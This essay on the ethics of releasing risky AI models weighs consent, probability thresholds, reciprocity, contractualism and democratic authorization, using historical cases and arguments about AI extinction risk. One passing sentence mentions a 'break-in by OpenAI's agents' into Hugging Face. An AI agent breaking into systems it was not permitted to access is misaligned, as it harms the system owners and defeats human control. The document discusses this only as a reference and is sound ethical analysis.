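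The remaining proposal is to seek consent from the people at risk or from their community. Asking each person would again let any one of them block the project. Steel notes that nearly all research affects outsiders in some way, even if it only makes parking near the clinic harder, so a strict rule of unanimous consent would stop medical research altogether. Asking the community as a whole avoids that result, but researchers often describe consultation as permission. US rules require researchers to consult the local community before running an emergency trial without individual consent. The Food and Drug Administration expects them to consider what people say but doesn't require them to comply. Similarly, a developer that invites public comments on a release and then proceeds regardless has consulted the public but should not claim to have its consent.

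### Consent from a group

Several philosophers have tried to keep some form of consent for decisions that affect many people. Jukka Varelius, who defends what he calls collective informed consent, accepts that individual vetoes are sometimes inappropriate. In those cases, he would give each person a say in proportion to their interest in the outcome. Someone who might lose a home to a new dam would have more say than someone who might lose a favorite picnic spot.

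This is a sensible answer to the person who blocks a hospital because it would spoil their view, but it helps much less with catastrophic risks. If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, almost everyone's life would be at stake, so almost everyone would have a heavy say, and we would still have to decide what to do when they disagree. Varelius also favors compensating people whose interests a decision infringes. That seems fair, but it is odd to owe compensation to someone who has consented. If you owe me money for the damage after I lose the vote, I evidently didn't give up my claim by voting.

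Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, argued that technology calls for a more extensive consent procedure than medicine does, but that each individual's judgment should carry less authority. Patients have usually accepted the purpose of medicine already and only have to decide about a particular treatment, but people often reject the purpose of a new technology. Dutch opponents of antennas for a faster mobile phone network, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld therefore wanted the public to debate what a technology is for, as well as how dangerous it is.

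The difference she describes is easy to see in AI. Someone who opens a chatbot account has at least decided that a chatbot is worth having. A non-user may think the product is pointless, and a consent form that covered only its risks would not record that objection.

Asveld would limit the individual's authority because of how we learn about risks. In medicine, she thinks, experts can usually establish how dangerous a treatment is and leave the patient to decide whether it is worth the danger. With technology, the two questions overlap, because estimates of the danger already depend on assumptions about how people will use the technology. Laypeople can help expose those assumptions, but a trained person may still be better at estimating the risk, so Asveld treats the public's contribution as advice. This is a good reason not to treat one resident's mistaken belief about what a model can do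 as decisive, but a weaker reason to let experts decide whether the town should bear the risk once they have estimated it, since Asveld herself regards that decision as a moral judgment to which laypeople can contribute.

Wong defends consent by defining it more broadly. He agrees that nobody could get explicit consent from everyone geoengineering would affect, including people not yet born. But he thinks this does not necessarily make a project illegitimate, because some theories of government do not require each person to decide directly. Someone who believes in representative democracy might be satisfied with hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide, meaning that people would accept those institutions under suitable conditions. Wong admits that it is unclear why hypothetical consent should count, since nobody has actually agreed to anything.

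In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) reply to critics who say that solar geoengineering must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. They argue that consent is not absolute and can be overridden. Even if they are right, overriding a refusal is different from receiving permission. A fire crew may break down my door to reach a burning house behind mine, but that doesn't mean I consented.

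Häggström applied this literature to AI in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. He begins with a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a one percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked very few, if any, of the world's eight billion people about GPT-5.

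Häggström is mainly worried that an AI system could take control from humanity or kill everyone, a risk he currently puts in double-digit percentages. Many people would dispute that figure, but his point about consent doesn't depend on it, because the same question arises over a much smaller chance that a model helps someone poison a water supply. He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would not want to halt AI development over a risk of human extinction below two percent. That may be a reasonable limit for Aaronson to set on risks to himself, but the other people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Agreeing to one such risk also wouldn't mean agreeing to a long series of them. Häggström warns that the danger accumulates if people apply the limit separately to every new model. At two percent each, 35 releases would leave humanity with a slightly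 worse than even chance of survival.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent is poorly suited to engineering projects that affect a whole society. But he says AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before going ahead. This would require elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who were well informed about it. In his view, neither condition was met when he wrote.

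Häggström's demand is reasonable, but he is asking for democratic authorization, and "consent" is a misleading name for that. If 70 percent of voters approved a release, the other 30 percent would still have said no. They might be obliged to accept the result, as people accept a tax they voted against, but they would not have waived any rights.

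## Judging a risk imposed without consent

Steel's point about his drive to work applies to much of ordinary life. A mother driving her children to school, a pilot and a crane operator all endanger people without asking them. If it were always wrong to expose people to a risk without their consent, then driving, flying and building would all be wrong, and the lack of consent would count as much against driving children to school as against releasing a dangerous model.

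If every risk of serious harm required consent, we would be permitted to do almost nothing, because most actions carry some chance, however small, of seriously harming somebody. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, a name that Binik (2017), in *Does benefit justify research with children?*, credits to Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff. Binik calls it "an impossible position" and explains that it arises because we require consent for acts that would otherwise violate someone's rights, so it seems natural to require it for risks as well.

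We could drop consent and accept any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. That would allow driving, but Binik notes that it is too permissive, since small benefits to many people can then outweigh serious risks to a few. It also ignores who chose the risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that this kind of calculation makes no moral distinction between facing a danger for one's own gain and exposing someone else to it for the same gain. A developer using it would reach the same answer whether the household with the endangered water supply had welcomed the release or asked the company to stop.

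In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that nobody may expose another person to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but that everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He weighs these claims by asking how a general rule would affect people's freedom and safety. Banning bicycles because a cyclist might hit someone would take away too much freedom, while letting people test explosives in their gardens would leave the neighbors too unsafe. On this view, the household can demand a good reason for a serious risk, but it can't veto every risk.

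### Probability thresholds

One way to avoid the paralysis is to count a risk as violating someone's rights only if the probability of harm is above a certain threshold. The risk from the mother on the school run would fall below it, and the risk from a drunk driver would be above it.

It is hard to set a limit on the risk people may impose on others without consent. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) summarizes Hansson's complaint that theories of rights provide no way to set one, and that a limit based only on the chance of harm would ignore the benefits. The paper also gives the example of someone firing a revolver with 1,000 chambers and a single bullet at an unsuspecting victim. A limit of one in a hundred would allow this, yet it seems plainly wrong. It would still seem wrong with a million chambers, when the gunman might be less likely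 to kill his victim than a careful driver is to kill somebody on a long journey, because the gunman, unlike the driver, has no reason for what he does.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* distinguishes risk that depends on probability from risk that depends on what is normal. This distinction could also separate the two cases. When a careful driver kills someone, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, such as failed brakes. When the revolver fires, nothing abnormal has happened, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. By this standard, a cyberattack by one of a model's millions of users would hardly be abnormal, while a novice building a working biological weapon would be, given how few novices finished the laboratory trial. But an assessor who ignored abnormal events would miss most of the worst events.

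A limit on each person's risk can look strict and still permit a great deal of harm in total. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Each person's risk is tiny, but the expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000. That number is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does.

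The one-in-a-million estimate may itself be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Suppose we are 99 percent sure of the one-in-a-million estimate, with a one percent chance that the experts have misunderstood the problem and the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error, and the expected deaths rise from 8,000 to about 88,000.

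Repetition causes a similar problem. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 post he wrote while working at OpenAI, Aaronson discusses his "Faust parameter", the chance of an existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, but it is the risk he would accept, not the risk he expects. He gave a separate estimate, also around 2 percent, of the chance that the generative AI race would play a central part in human extinction.

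The chance of surviving 35 releases at 2 percent risk each is about 49 percent (0.98^35) if the risks are independent. Keeping the total risk at 2 percent would then limit each release to about 0.06 percent. But if a single unknown fact, such as whether anyone can control models of this kind, settled the outcome of every release, the total could stay near 2 percent. A risk tolerance is therefore hard to interpret unless the person stating it also says how many times others may take that risk. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as others who warned about AI, and that the least he could do was update, so he may no longer accept the 2 percent.

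The other way to avoid the paralysis is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate those they endanger. But if the mother had to compensate every pedestrian she drove past, driving to the school would be impractical. She could instead pay only when she hits someone, but then she couldn't compensate a pedestrian she kills.

### Reciprocity

In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a test that explains why driving seems acceptable without a threshold. Two pilots flying in the same area put each other at roughly equal risk of a collision. A family on the ground poses no comparable risk to either pilot, so if a plane crashes into their house, the plane's owner should pay. Fletcher was writing about who should pay for accidents, but the idea extends to who may create the danger. By that test, drivers may endanger one another because each imposes about as much risk on the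 others as they impose in return.

Two companies that both run AI agents on the internet might be in the pilots' position. The household isn't, because it doesn't expose the developer or the attacker to any danger like an attack on the water supply. Criminals may find its old router easy to take over and use against other people, but one neglected router is much less dangerous.

Weapons uplift imposes a one-way risk on the household. The risk looks more mutual because an epidemic could also kill the developer's staff, but they helped to create that risk, and the household imposed none on them. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger in his flat is in danger from it too, but his neighbours still face a risk that they did nothing to create.

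Reciprocity also permits some risks it shouldn't. Two neighbors who both store dynamite in their cellars treat each other equally, but an explosion could kill a child across the street. Two rival AI developers could likewise argue that each exposes the other to the same danger, but that wouldn't justify the risk to people outside the industry.

### Hansson's equitable system

Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, then asks when others may override that right. In the version that Rogers and colleagues quote, they may do so only if the exposure is part of a social practice that persistently seeks justice and works to the exposed person's advantage. She must in effect accept the practice by using its advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk.

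Driving passes Hansson's test fairly easily, because people who never drive still eat food that arrives by lorry and can vote for speed limits. He also allows groups to exchange different risks. Workers in one industry may face danger on the job while other people live near a polluting factory, as long as everyone gains from both the work and the factory's products. The requirement to seek justice rules out exchanges in which poor workers take the danger for a meager wage and their employers collect most of the gain. A benevolent dictator could not impose the risks either, because the people exposed to them must have equal influence.

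For cyberattacks, whether the household benefits depends on what counts as the practice. If it is the use of computers in general, the household benefits every time it turns on a tap that a computer helps to control. If it is the release of models that can break into computers, the benefit is less clear. The household might gain because its water company uses such a model to find weaknesses before criminals do. But a small water company that can't afford the staff to fix those weaknesses may be attacked without gaining that protection. A developer could improve its case by giving such companies early access and help with repairs, but the household would still have no influence if the developer decided alone.

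Weapons uplift fails for the same reason, and the benefits may be shared even less evenly. The biological knowledge that helps a weapons builder might also give someone in a rich country a better cancer treatment, while a farmer whose nearest clinic has no electricity would face the danger and get little benefit.

Hansson requires that people accept a practice by using its advantages. This is a form of tacit consent, which people give through their conduct without saying so. A diner who orders soup tacitly agrees to pay for it. The order counts as consent because everyone knows what ordering means and the diner could have left. Hansson's test is more demanding than the argument that widespread use amounts to public consent, because he also requires fairness and influence. But his acceptance requirement has the same weakness as that argument, and I would give it little weight when people can't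 avoid the danger by giving up the benefit.

Rogers and colleagues found the whole test difficult to use when they applied it to an ideal breast screening service, a commercial genetic test and a guideline that lowered the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure. All three can lead doctors to diagnose people who would have been better off without a diagnosis. The test was difficult to use partly because healthcare, like AI, has no clear boundaries. They still found that it directed attention to the right matters, and concluded that at least some preventive practices of this kind are not justifiable.

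### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists hold that people may impose a risk only if they could justify it to each person affected. This rules out adding up minor benefits to millions of people and weighing the total against one person's death. The justification has to satisfy the person with the strongest complaint.

Whether a risk is justifiable to each person can depend on whether we judge it before or after the harm occurs. Suppose a vaccine prevents a serious childhood illness but kills one child in a million. Before anyone receives it, every child has better prospects with the vaccine, so it seems justifiable to each of them. Afterward, it may not seem justifiable to the parents whose healthy daughter it killed. Philosophers call judging the risk beforehand the ex ante approach and judging it afterward the ex post approach.

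Johann Frick has argued influentially against judging afterward. One attraction of judging beforehand is that it can permit valuable activities such as driving. Almost everyone gains more from living in a society with cars than they lose from the risk of a crash, even though cars in a large country are certain to kill somebody. Defenders of judging afterward reply that their approach need not forbid such activities either. Their position has some force, because a person's odds partly reflect what we don't know about him. Steigleder discusses an example from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, in which a poison in factory air gives a quarter of the workers a lung disease. If the disease strikes only those with certain physical traits, then no worker really had a one-in-four chance, because some were always going to get ill and we didn't know which.

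Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that could help people both defend against cyberattacks and carry them out. Judging beforehand would favor the release if each household could expect more protection than danger, but would count against it if people in poorly defended towns could expect to be worse off. Judging afterward, we would have to justify the release to the family of a patient who died when an attacker used the model to shut down a hospital. A small benefit to millions of other people, such as less typing, would be hard to offer the family as a justification.

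If a model could help people build weapons, the cancer patient might still have reason to accept its release beforehand, in the hope of a promised treatment. The farmer would not, so the developer couldn't justify the release to everyone. If an attack came, we would have to justify the release to its victims, and a treatment that hadn't arrived yet would do little to justify it.

### Where the tests disagree

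Suppose a model saves each of a country's 50 million people an hour of paperwork a week, but attackers also use it against hospitals and water companies, killing 100 people a year. The model saves 2.6 billion hours a year, or 26 million hours (nearly 3,000 years) for each death. Anyone who only adds up the benefits will probably approve of the model.

| Test | Everyone shares the danger equally (2 in a million a year) | The danger falls on 100,000 people in badly defended towns (1 in 1,000 a year) |
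|---|---|---|
| Total benefits against total costs | Passes | Passes |
| Reciprocity | Fails, since the victims impose no similar danger | Fails |
| Hansson's equitable system | Could pass if people have a say in the risk | Fails unless the towns receive protection or a larger share of the benefits |
| Justifiable to each person beforehand | Probably passes | Fails for people in the towns |
| Justifiable to each person afterward | Fails, since people die for other people's convenience | Fails |

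I trust tests that distinguish between the people who bear a risk and the people who benefit from it more than tests that don't. If the danger falls mainly on people who gain little, it is hard to see why they should accept it. The assessor therefore needs to know who is likely to be harmed, as well as how many.

Judging a weapon's risk only by each person's odds of dying misses whether the deaths would happen separately or together. If one release gives each of 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, and another carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone together, each person faces the same odds and the expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases. But the first release will almost certainly kill roughly 8,000 people, each of whom will have a complaint, while the second will almost certainly kill nobody and leave nobody with a complaint.

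Judging a risk after its outcome is known could make a chance of extinction look better than a steady toll of accidents. That seems wrong to me, since only extinction would leave nobody alive to recover from the mistake. A sensible contractualist would give weight now to the complaints people would have if the worst happened, but it isn't obvious how much.

### Hypothetical consent and risky surgery

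A developer might try to avoid these disagreements by arguing that everyone would accept the risk if they understood it. This is the hypothetical consent that Wong discusses, applied to the risk itself instead of to the institutions that decide about it. Doctors rely partly on hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient, since they assume he would want to live.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most developed argument that a rational person might accept a very large risk from AI. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to dangerous surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and objects to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but without it he will soon die anyway. Everyone alive today is also on course to die, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence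 that obeyed us might cure disease and reverse aging.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if

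(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the AI safer, though people keep dying in the meantime. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research reduces it by a tenth every year, his formula puts the best launch time at about nine years, when the AI would still have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

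The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed death rate. In the formula, an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5 percent of people die every year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. At that rate, the best wait in this example would be about 20 years. Today's population would die faster as it aged, so the answer is probably between 20 years and the original figure. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

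He also leaves future generations out of the calculation. In a critical reply, Häggström agrees that one should consider both the benefits and the dangers, and so do I. The surgery comparison usefully corrects anyone who treats the present as safe. But it omits that the patient decides whether to have surgery, which is the most important fact about surgery when judging legitimacy.

This matters even if the surgeon's figures are right. Bostrom says the choice depends on, among other things, the patient's tolerance for risk and how much he values years in the distant future. A surgeon can't learn these from an X-ray. Bostrom also observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, and that they might still refuse if offered an additional $10,000 or an extra year of life. The extra year makes the bet favorable on average, so a favorable average doesn't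 show that people would agree.

People would also disagree for good reasons. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A man dying of heart failure might accept a 19 percent risk, while his healthy granddaughter might want to wait until it was far lower. Even if we knew what each would choose, we would still have to decide which of them gets to choose for both. Hansson similarly objects to hypothetical consent in general, because even under ideal conditions we couldn't expect everyone to adopt the same rule about risk.

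The surgery argument is much weaker when a developer uses it to justify an ordinary release. A model that drafts letters and finds software bugs will not give anyone 1,400 years of life. If it gave every person on Earth one extra day, the same calculation would justify a one-in-14,600 chance of killing everybody, or about 550,000 expected deaths. Some people might accept that risk for themselves, but I doubt many would want a company to make the decision for them.

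Research with children is a better comparison, because young children can't consent. Binik accepts that a treatment's medical benefit to a child can justify its risks to that child. She is more skeptical when researchers appeal to other benefits, such as the moral education a child might get from taking part. This is partly because critics of such arguments have shown that researchers would need to establish a significant likelihood of benefit, more than a mere possibility. A developer that justifies a release by possible future cures would also need to show that those cures are significantly likely. Even when a treatment is clearly good for a child, its inventor may not give it to her unless a parent or someone else responsible for her agrees.

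*Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) distinguishes between people who decide on a risk, people who benefit from it and people exposed to it. A patient choosing surgery is usually all three. With AI, the public may be exposed and may also benefit, but it often has no part in the decision. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who depend on someone else's decisions in this way are at risk of domination. A kind and well-informed developer might make better choices than the public would, but the public would still depend on that developer staying kind.

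An expected benefit to everyone is therefore a good reason for someone with authority to permit a release, but it doesn't give the developer that authority. Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise, and he says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He recommends moving quickly toward advanced AI but being ready to slow down before full deployment.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing to release a model can also harm people who were never asked. If the model would have helped chemists find a lifesaving drug a year earlier, some patients will die during that year without having consented to the delay.

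Defenders also need dangerous capabilities, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them before a criminal finds them. Safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Bostrom warns that a pause could expose people for longer to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system would have reduced. It could also push the work toward less scrupulous developers or into secret military programs.

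In Steigleder's theory, people usually have some claims to assistance as well as claims against being harmed, so a dying patient may have a real complaint against a developer who withholds a product, even if the developer has only failed to help. But the complaint holds only if the developer could have helped and had no good reason to refuse, and danger to other people is often a good reason. A pharmacist who won't sell a customer's sleeping pills to a stranger has not wronged the stranger in the way that a poisoner would.

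The benefits and dangers can also sometimes be separated. A developer can give hospitals a tool for finding flaws before offering it to the public, or let chemists search for drugs while blocking help with weapons. These restrictions may fail, and they hinder legitimate users, as Hugging Face discovered. Still, a developer who claims that refusal would lead to deaths should have to show that a more limited release would not prevent most of them. In Bostrom's own models, when researchers learn more about a system by testing it, the best plan is usually to wait briefly and launch sooner if the tests go well. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

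A developer may say that a rival will release a similar model anyway. If this is true, an assessor should lower the estimate of how much refusing the release would protect the household. But the developer still lacks permission to impose the risk, just as a burglar has no defense in saying that someone else would have robbed the house that night.

There may be no release date that leaves everybody as safe as they would like to be. The man with heart failure will lose time if the release is late, and his granddaughter will face more danger if it is early. Each can give the other a reason for preferring a different date, and neither has to be selfish or confused to do so.

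## What democratic authorization requires

The man with heart failure and his granddaughter can't each have their own release date, because a single release exposes them both. Giving each a veto would always favor the granddaughter, and letting the developer decide alone would give neither of them any influence. A vote gives each an equal share in the decision, though he may still lose.

A collective decision can replace unanimous consent when a risk can't be limited to the people who accept it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) lists the usual defenses of democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, respects people's moral equality, prevents domination and draws on what many people know. The household with the endangered water supply would have only a tiny say in a national vote, but it could also testify, campaign and help vote out officials who got the decision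 wrong, powers it doesn't have over a developer.

A household that votes no and loses has to live with the decision, but the body that made it had some right to settle the disagreement, provided it is accountable to the people exposed to the risk.

### Conditions for experimenting on society

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects come to light only once people use it. He starts from the rules for medical research and adapts them into sixteen conditions. Conditions 10 to 13 stand in for individual informed consent:

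- Condition 10: the experimental subjects are informed.
- Condition 11: democratically legitimized bodies approve the experiment.
- Condition 12: the subjects can influence how others set up, carry out, monitor, evaluate, adapt and stop the experiment.
- Condition 13: the subjects can withdraw.

Van de Poel calls condition 11 "a form of collective consent", though he recognizes that a majority may demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people. He relies on conditions 12 and 13 and three conditions about justice to prevent this. The experiment should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or particularly benefit them (condition 14). It should distribute hazards and benefits fairly (15), and any harm should be reversible or, if it can't be reversed, compensated (16).

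The right to withdraw is the hardest of these to apply to AI. It works best when organizers can exclude individual homes from a risk. In Cairns, Australia, a project released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue fever. According to *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns*, the organizers decided to seek written consent from every household in the pilot suburbs. *Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* adds that the project left out the homes of the few people who declined. Even those people could withdraw only partly, because mosquitoes fly. An AI developer can't exclude one home from the risk of an epidemic, so the power to stop a release for everyone has to replace the right to withdraw.

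Van de Poel says that his conditions are "not intended as a checklist" and that strong moral reasons can override them. An assessor still needs something short enough to apply to a particular decision. Six questions cover most of what his conditions and the nature of permission require:

1. Does the deciding body answer to the people exposed?
2. Did it decide on this risk specifically, and not just on technology or economic policy in general?
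3. Did it have the findings about the risk, including the unwelcome ones?
4. Could it have said no?
5. Can it reverse the decision, and would a reversal still help?
6. Do people in the minority keep some protection?

A weak answer to one question weakens an authorization but doesn't always invalidate it. The fourth question is an exception, because a body that couldn't refuse hasn't permitted anything. The answer to the fifth depends on the product, since a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

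### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. When Harvard planned a special laboratory for it, residents worried that a dangerous microbe might escape. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by activists opposed to much of this research, reports that the Cambridge City Council voted 5–4 on July 7, 1976, for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required the two strictest levels of laboratory containment, P3 and P4. The council later extended it for another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

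The council also set up a review board of residents. It had seven members according to Cambridge Day, a local news site, or nine according to the activists at the time. None had experience in biological research, and they included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they agreed that the research should continue under safety rules.

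On February 7, 1977, Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. The council then adopted the board's recommendations 9–0. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added local requirements to the federal guidelines and banned experiments that needed stronger safeguards than P3 containment combined with a specified class of safer host organism. A new city committee reviewed every proposal and inspected laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their premises.

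Cambridge does well on nearly every question. An elected council decided on this particular research after its panel had spent four months on the evidence, and the council had already shown through the moratorium that it could refuse. It also revisited its decision. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) describes how the council revived the review board when companies wanted to use the technique commercially. The council amended the rules in 1981.

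The process still had flaws. The activists complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides at the council's hearings, and that the moratorium left out work they thought equally dangerous. The council's decision could also affect other towns. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councilor Barbara Ackerman argued that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighboring town. A microbe that escaped in Cambridge could also have traveled to Belmont, whose residents had no vote on the Cambridge council.

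### Austria, 1978

Austria held its vote at a much later stage of the technology. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE says that the Zwentendorf reactor, about 35 kilometers west of Vienna, was complete and fully licensed when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum. The strongest argument for starting the reactor was the money already spent on it.

On November 5, voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant by 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent, a difference of about 30,000 votes. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a page from the House of Austrian History, gives the yes vote as 49.33 percent, which must be a slip because the two shares would not add up to 100. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* puts turnout at 64.1 percent, so only about 32 percent of the electorate voted no.

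Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they didn't object to the reactor. The margin was so small that we can't tell whether Austrians were rejecting the reactor's risk or voting against the chancellor. An election in which AI was one of twenty issues would be even harder to interpret.

The vote shows that a public can refuse an expensive finished product. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. *After the Referendum* puts the total cost, including the eventual liquidation of the company, at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Van de Poel describes David Collingridge's dilemma, which explains why such late decisions are common. Early on, a technology is easy to change but people know little about its effects. By the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change easily. A sensible response is to ask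 for permission in stages, so that people can still refuse without great expense once the evidence is available.

The refusal was also easier to reverse than an acceptance might have been. Kreisky and his successors kept exploring ways to start the reactor until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. If voters had approved the reactor and an accident had followed, a later vote could not have undone the contamination.

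### The Florida Keys, 2016

The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. The mosquitoes carried a gene that kills most of their offspring, which Oxitec hoped would shrink the local population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016, and the mosquito control district put it to voters in November.

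| Electorate | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 65% against |
| Monroe County | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% for |

These figures come from Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. The yes side won the county by 6,306 votes, nearly ten times the number of people who voted in Key Haven. The people closest to the trial could not have changed the county result even if they had all voted the same way.

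Both votes were advisory. The decision belonged to an elected mosquito control board, with three of its five seats on the ballot the same day (WLRN, 2016). The board approved the contract 3–2 (Gov1, *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*). But its chairman, Phil Goodman, expected the trial to take place elsewhere in the county. He also said that Key Haven voters had received bad information about safety (Medical Xpress, *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika*, 2016).

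The county had a good claim to decide whether to fight the disease this way, since all its residents could benefit, but Key Haven had a better claim to decide whether the first release should happen among its own houses. Moving the trial would respect both claims, if the new location agreed. A government can sometimes do the same with AI, for instance by letting a few willing hospitals try an agent first, but it can't confine the risks of a model that helps people make weapons to the places that voted for it.

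| Question | Cambridge | Austria | Florida Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to those exposed? | Mostly; nearby towns had no vote | Mostly; people downstream on the Danube had no vote | Disputed between neighborhood and county |
| Decided on this risk? | Yes | Partly; Kreisky's future was also at stake | Yes |
| Had the findings? | Yes, after four months of study | Probably, after years of public debate | Doubtful |
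| Could say no? | Yes | Yes, at great expense | The board could; the voters could only advise |
| Reversible? | Yes, and the council revised its rules | Refusal, yes; an accident, no | Probably, since most offspring die |
| Protected minorities? | Partly, through safety rules and inspections | Never tested, since the reactor never ran | Only if the trial moved |

### People who are exposed but have no vote

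A widely held principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who gets to vote. Belmont, for example, might face escaped microbes if Cambridge allowed the research and basement laboratories if Cambridge banned it. Goodin argued that the electorate would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect to avoid this circularity. Taken literally, that would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. His second-best alternatives included limiting what a group may do to outsiders and making it compensate them.

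AI that helps people make biological weapons could cause an epidemic that reaches almost anyone, so the principle that everyone affected should have a say is less absurd here than usual when taken literally. A parliament that permits a model's release represents only its own country's voters, but foreigners face the same danger. A treaty could give their governments a part in the decision. Until one exists, national authorization represents only a fraction of the people at risk, though usually a much larger fraction than a developer can claim to represent.

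Children and future people can't vote under any arrangement. Parents and other adults can speak for living children, whose interests overlap with their own, but nobody has been appointed to speak for people born in 2100, who also can't punish a government that neglects them. Their best protection is for today's decisions to remain reversible, which is a strong reason not to authorize a risk of permanent catastrophe by an ordinary vote.

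Extending the vote to outsiders can also go wrong, by including people who have strong opinions about a risk but little exposure to it. Roen reports that a petition against the Florida trial collected more than 168,000 signatures, though the area has only 75,000 inhabitants, so at least 93,000 signers must have lived elsewhere. Some may have worried that the mosquitoes would spread, but most would have faced far less danger from the trial than Key Haven residents, and far less risk of catching Zika in Key West if the trial never happened.

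### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each release were left to the developer, harmful releases would happen too often even if every developer sincerely wanted the best for the public. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm and brought in a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

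If *N* developers each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of error, the probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore about 65 percent. If release required approval from at least six of the ten, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 6,800.

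That improvement depends on the errors being independent. Real developers read the same research and often want to launch for the same commercial reasons. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 percent whether they voted or not. The actual benefit of voting lies between these extremes, and it grows when the voters include people who don't share the developers' assumptions.

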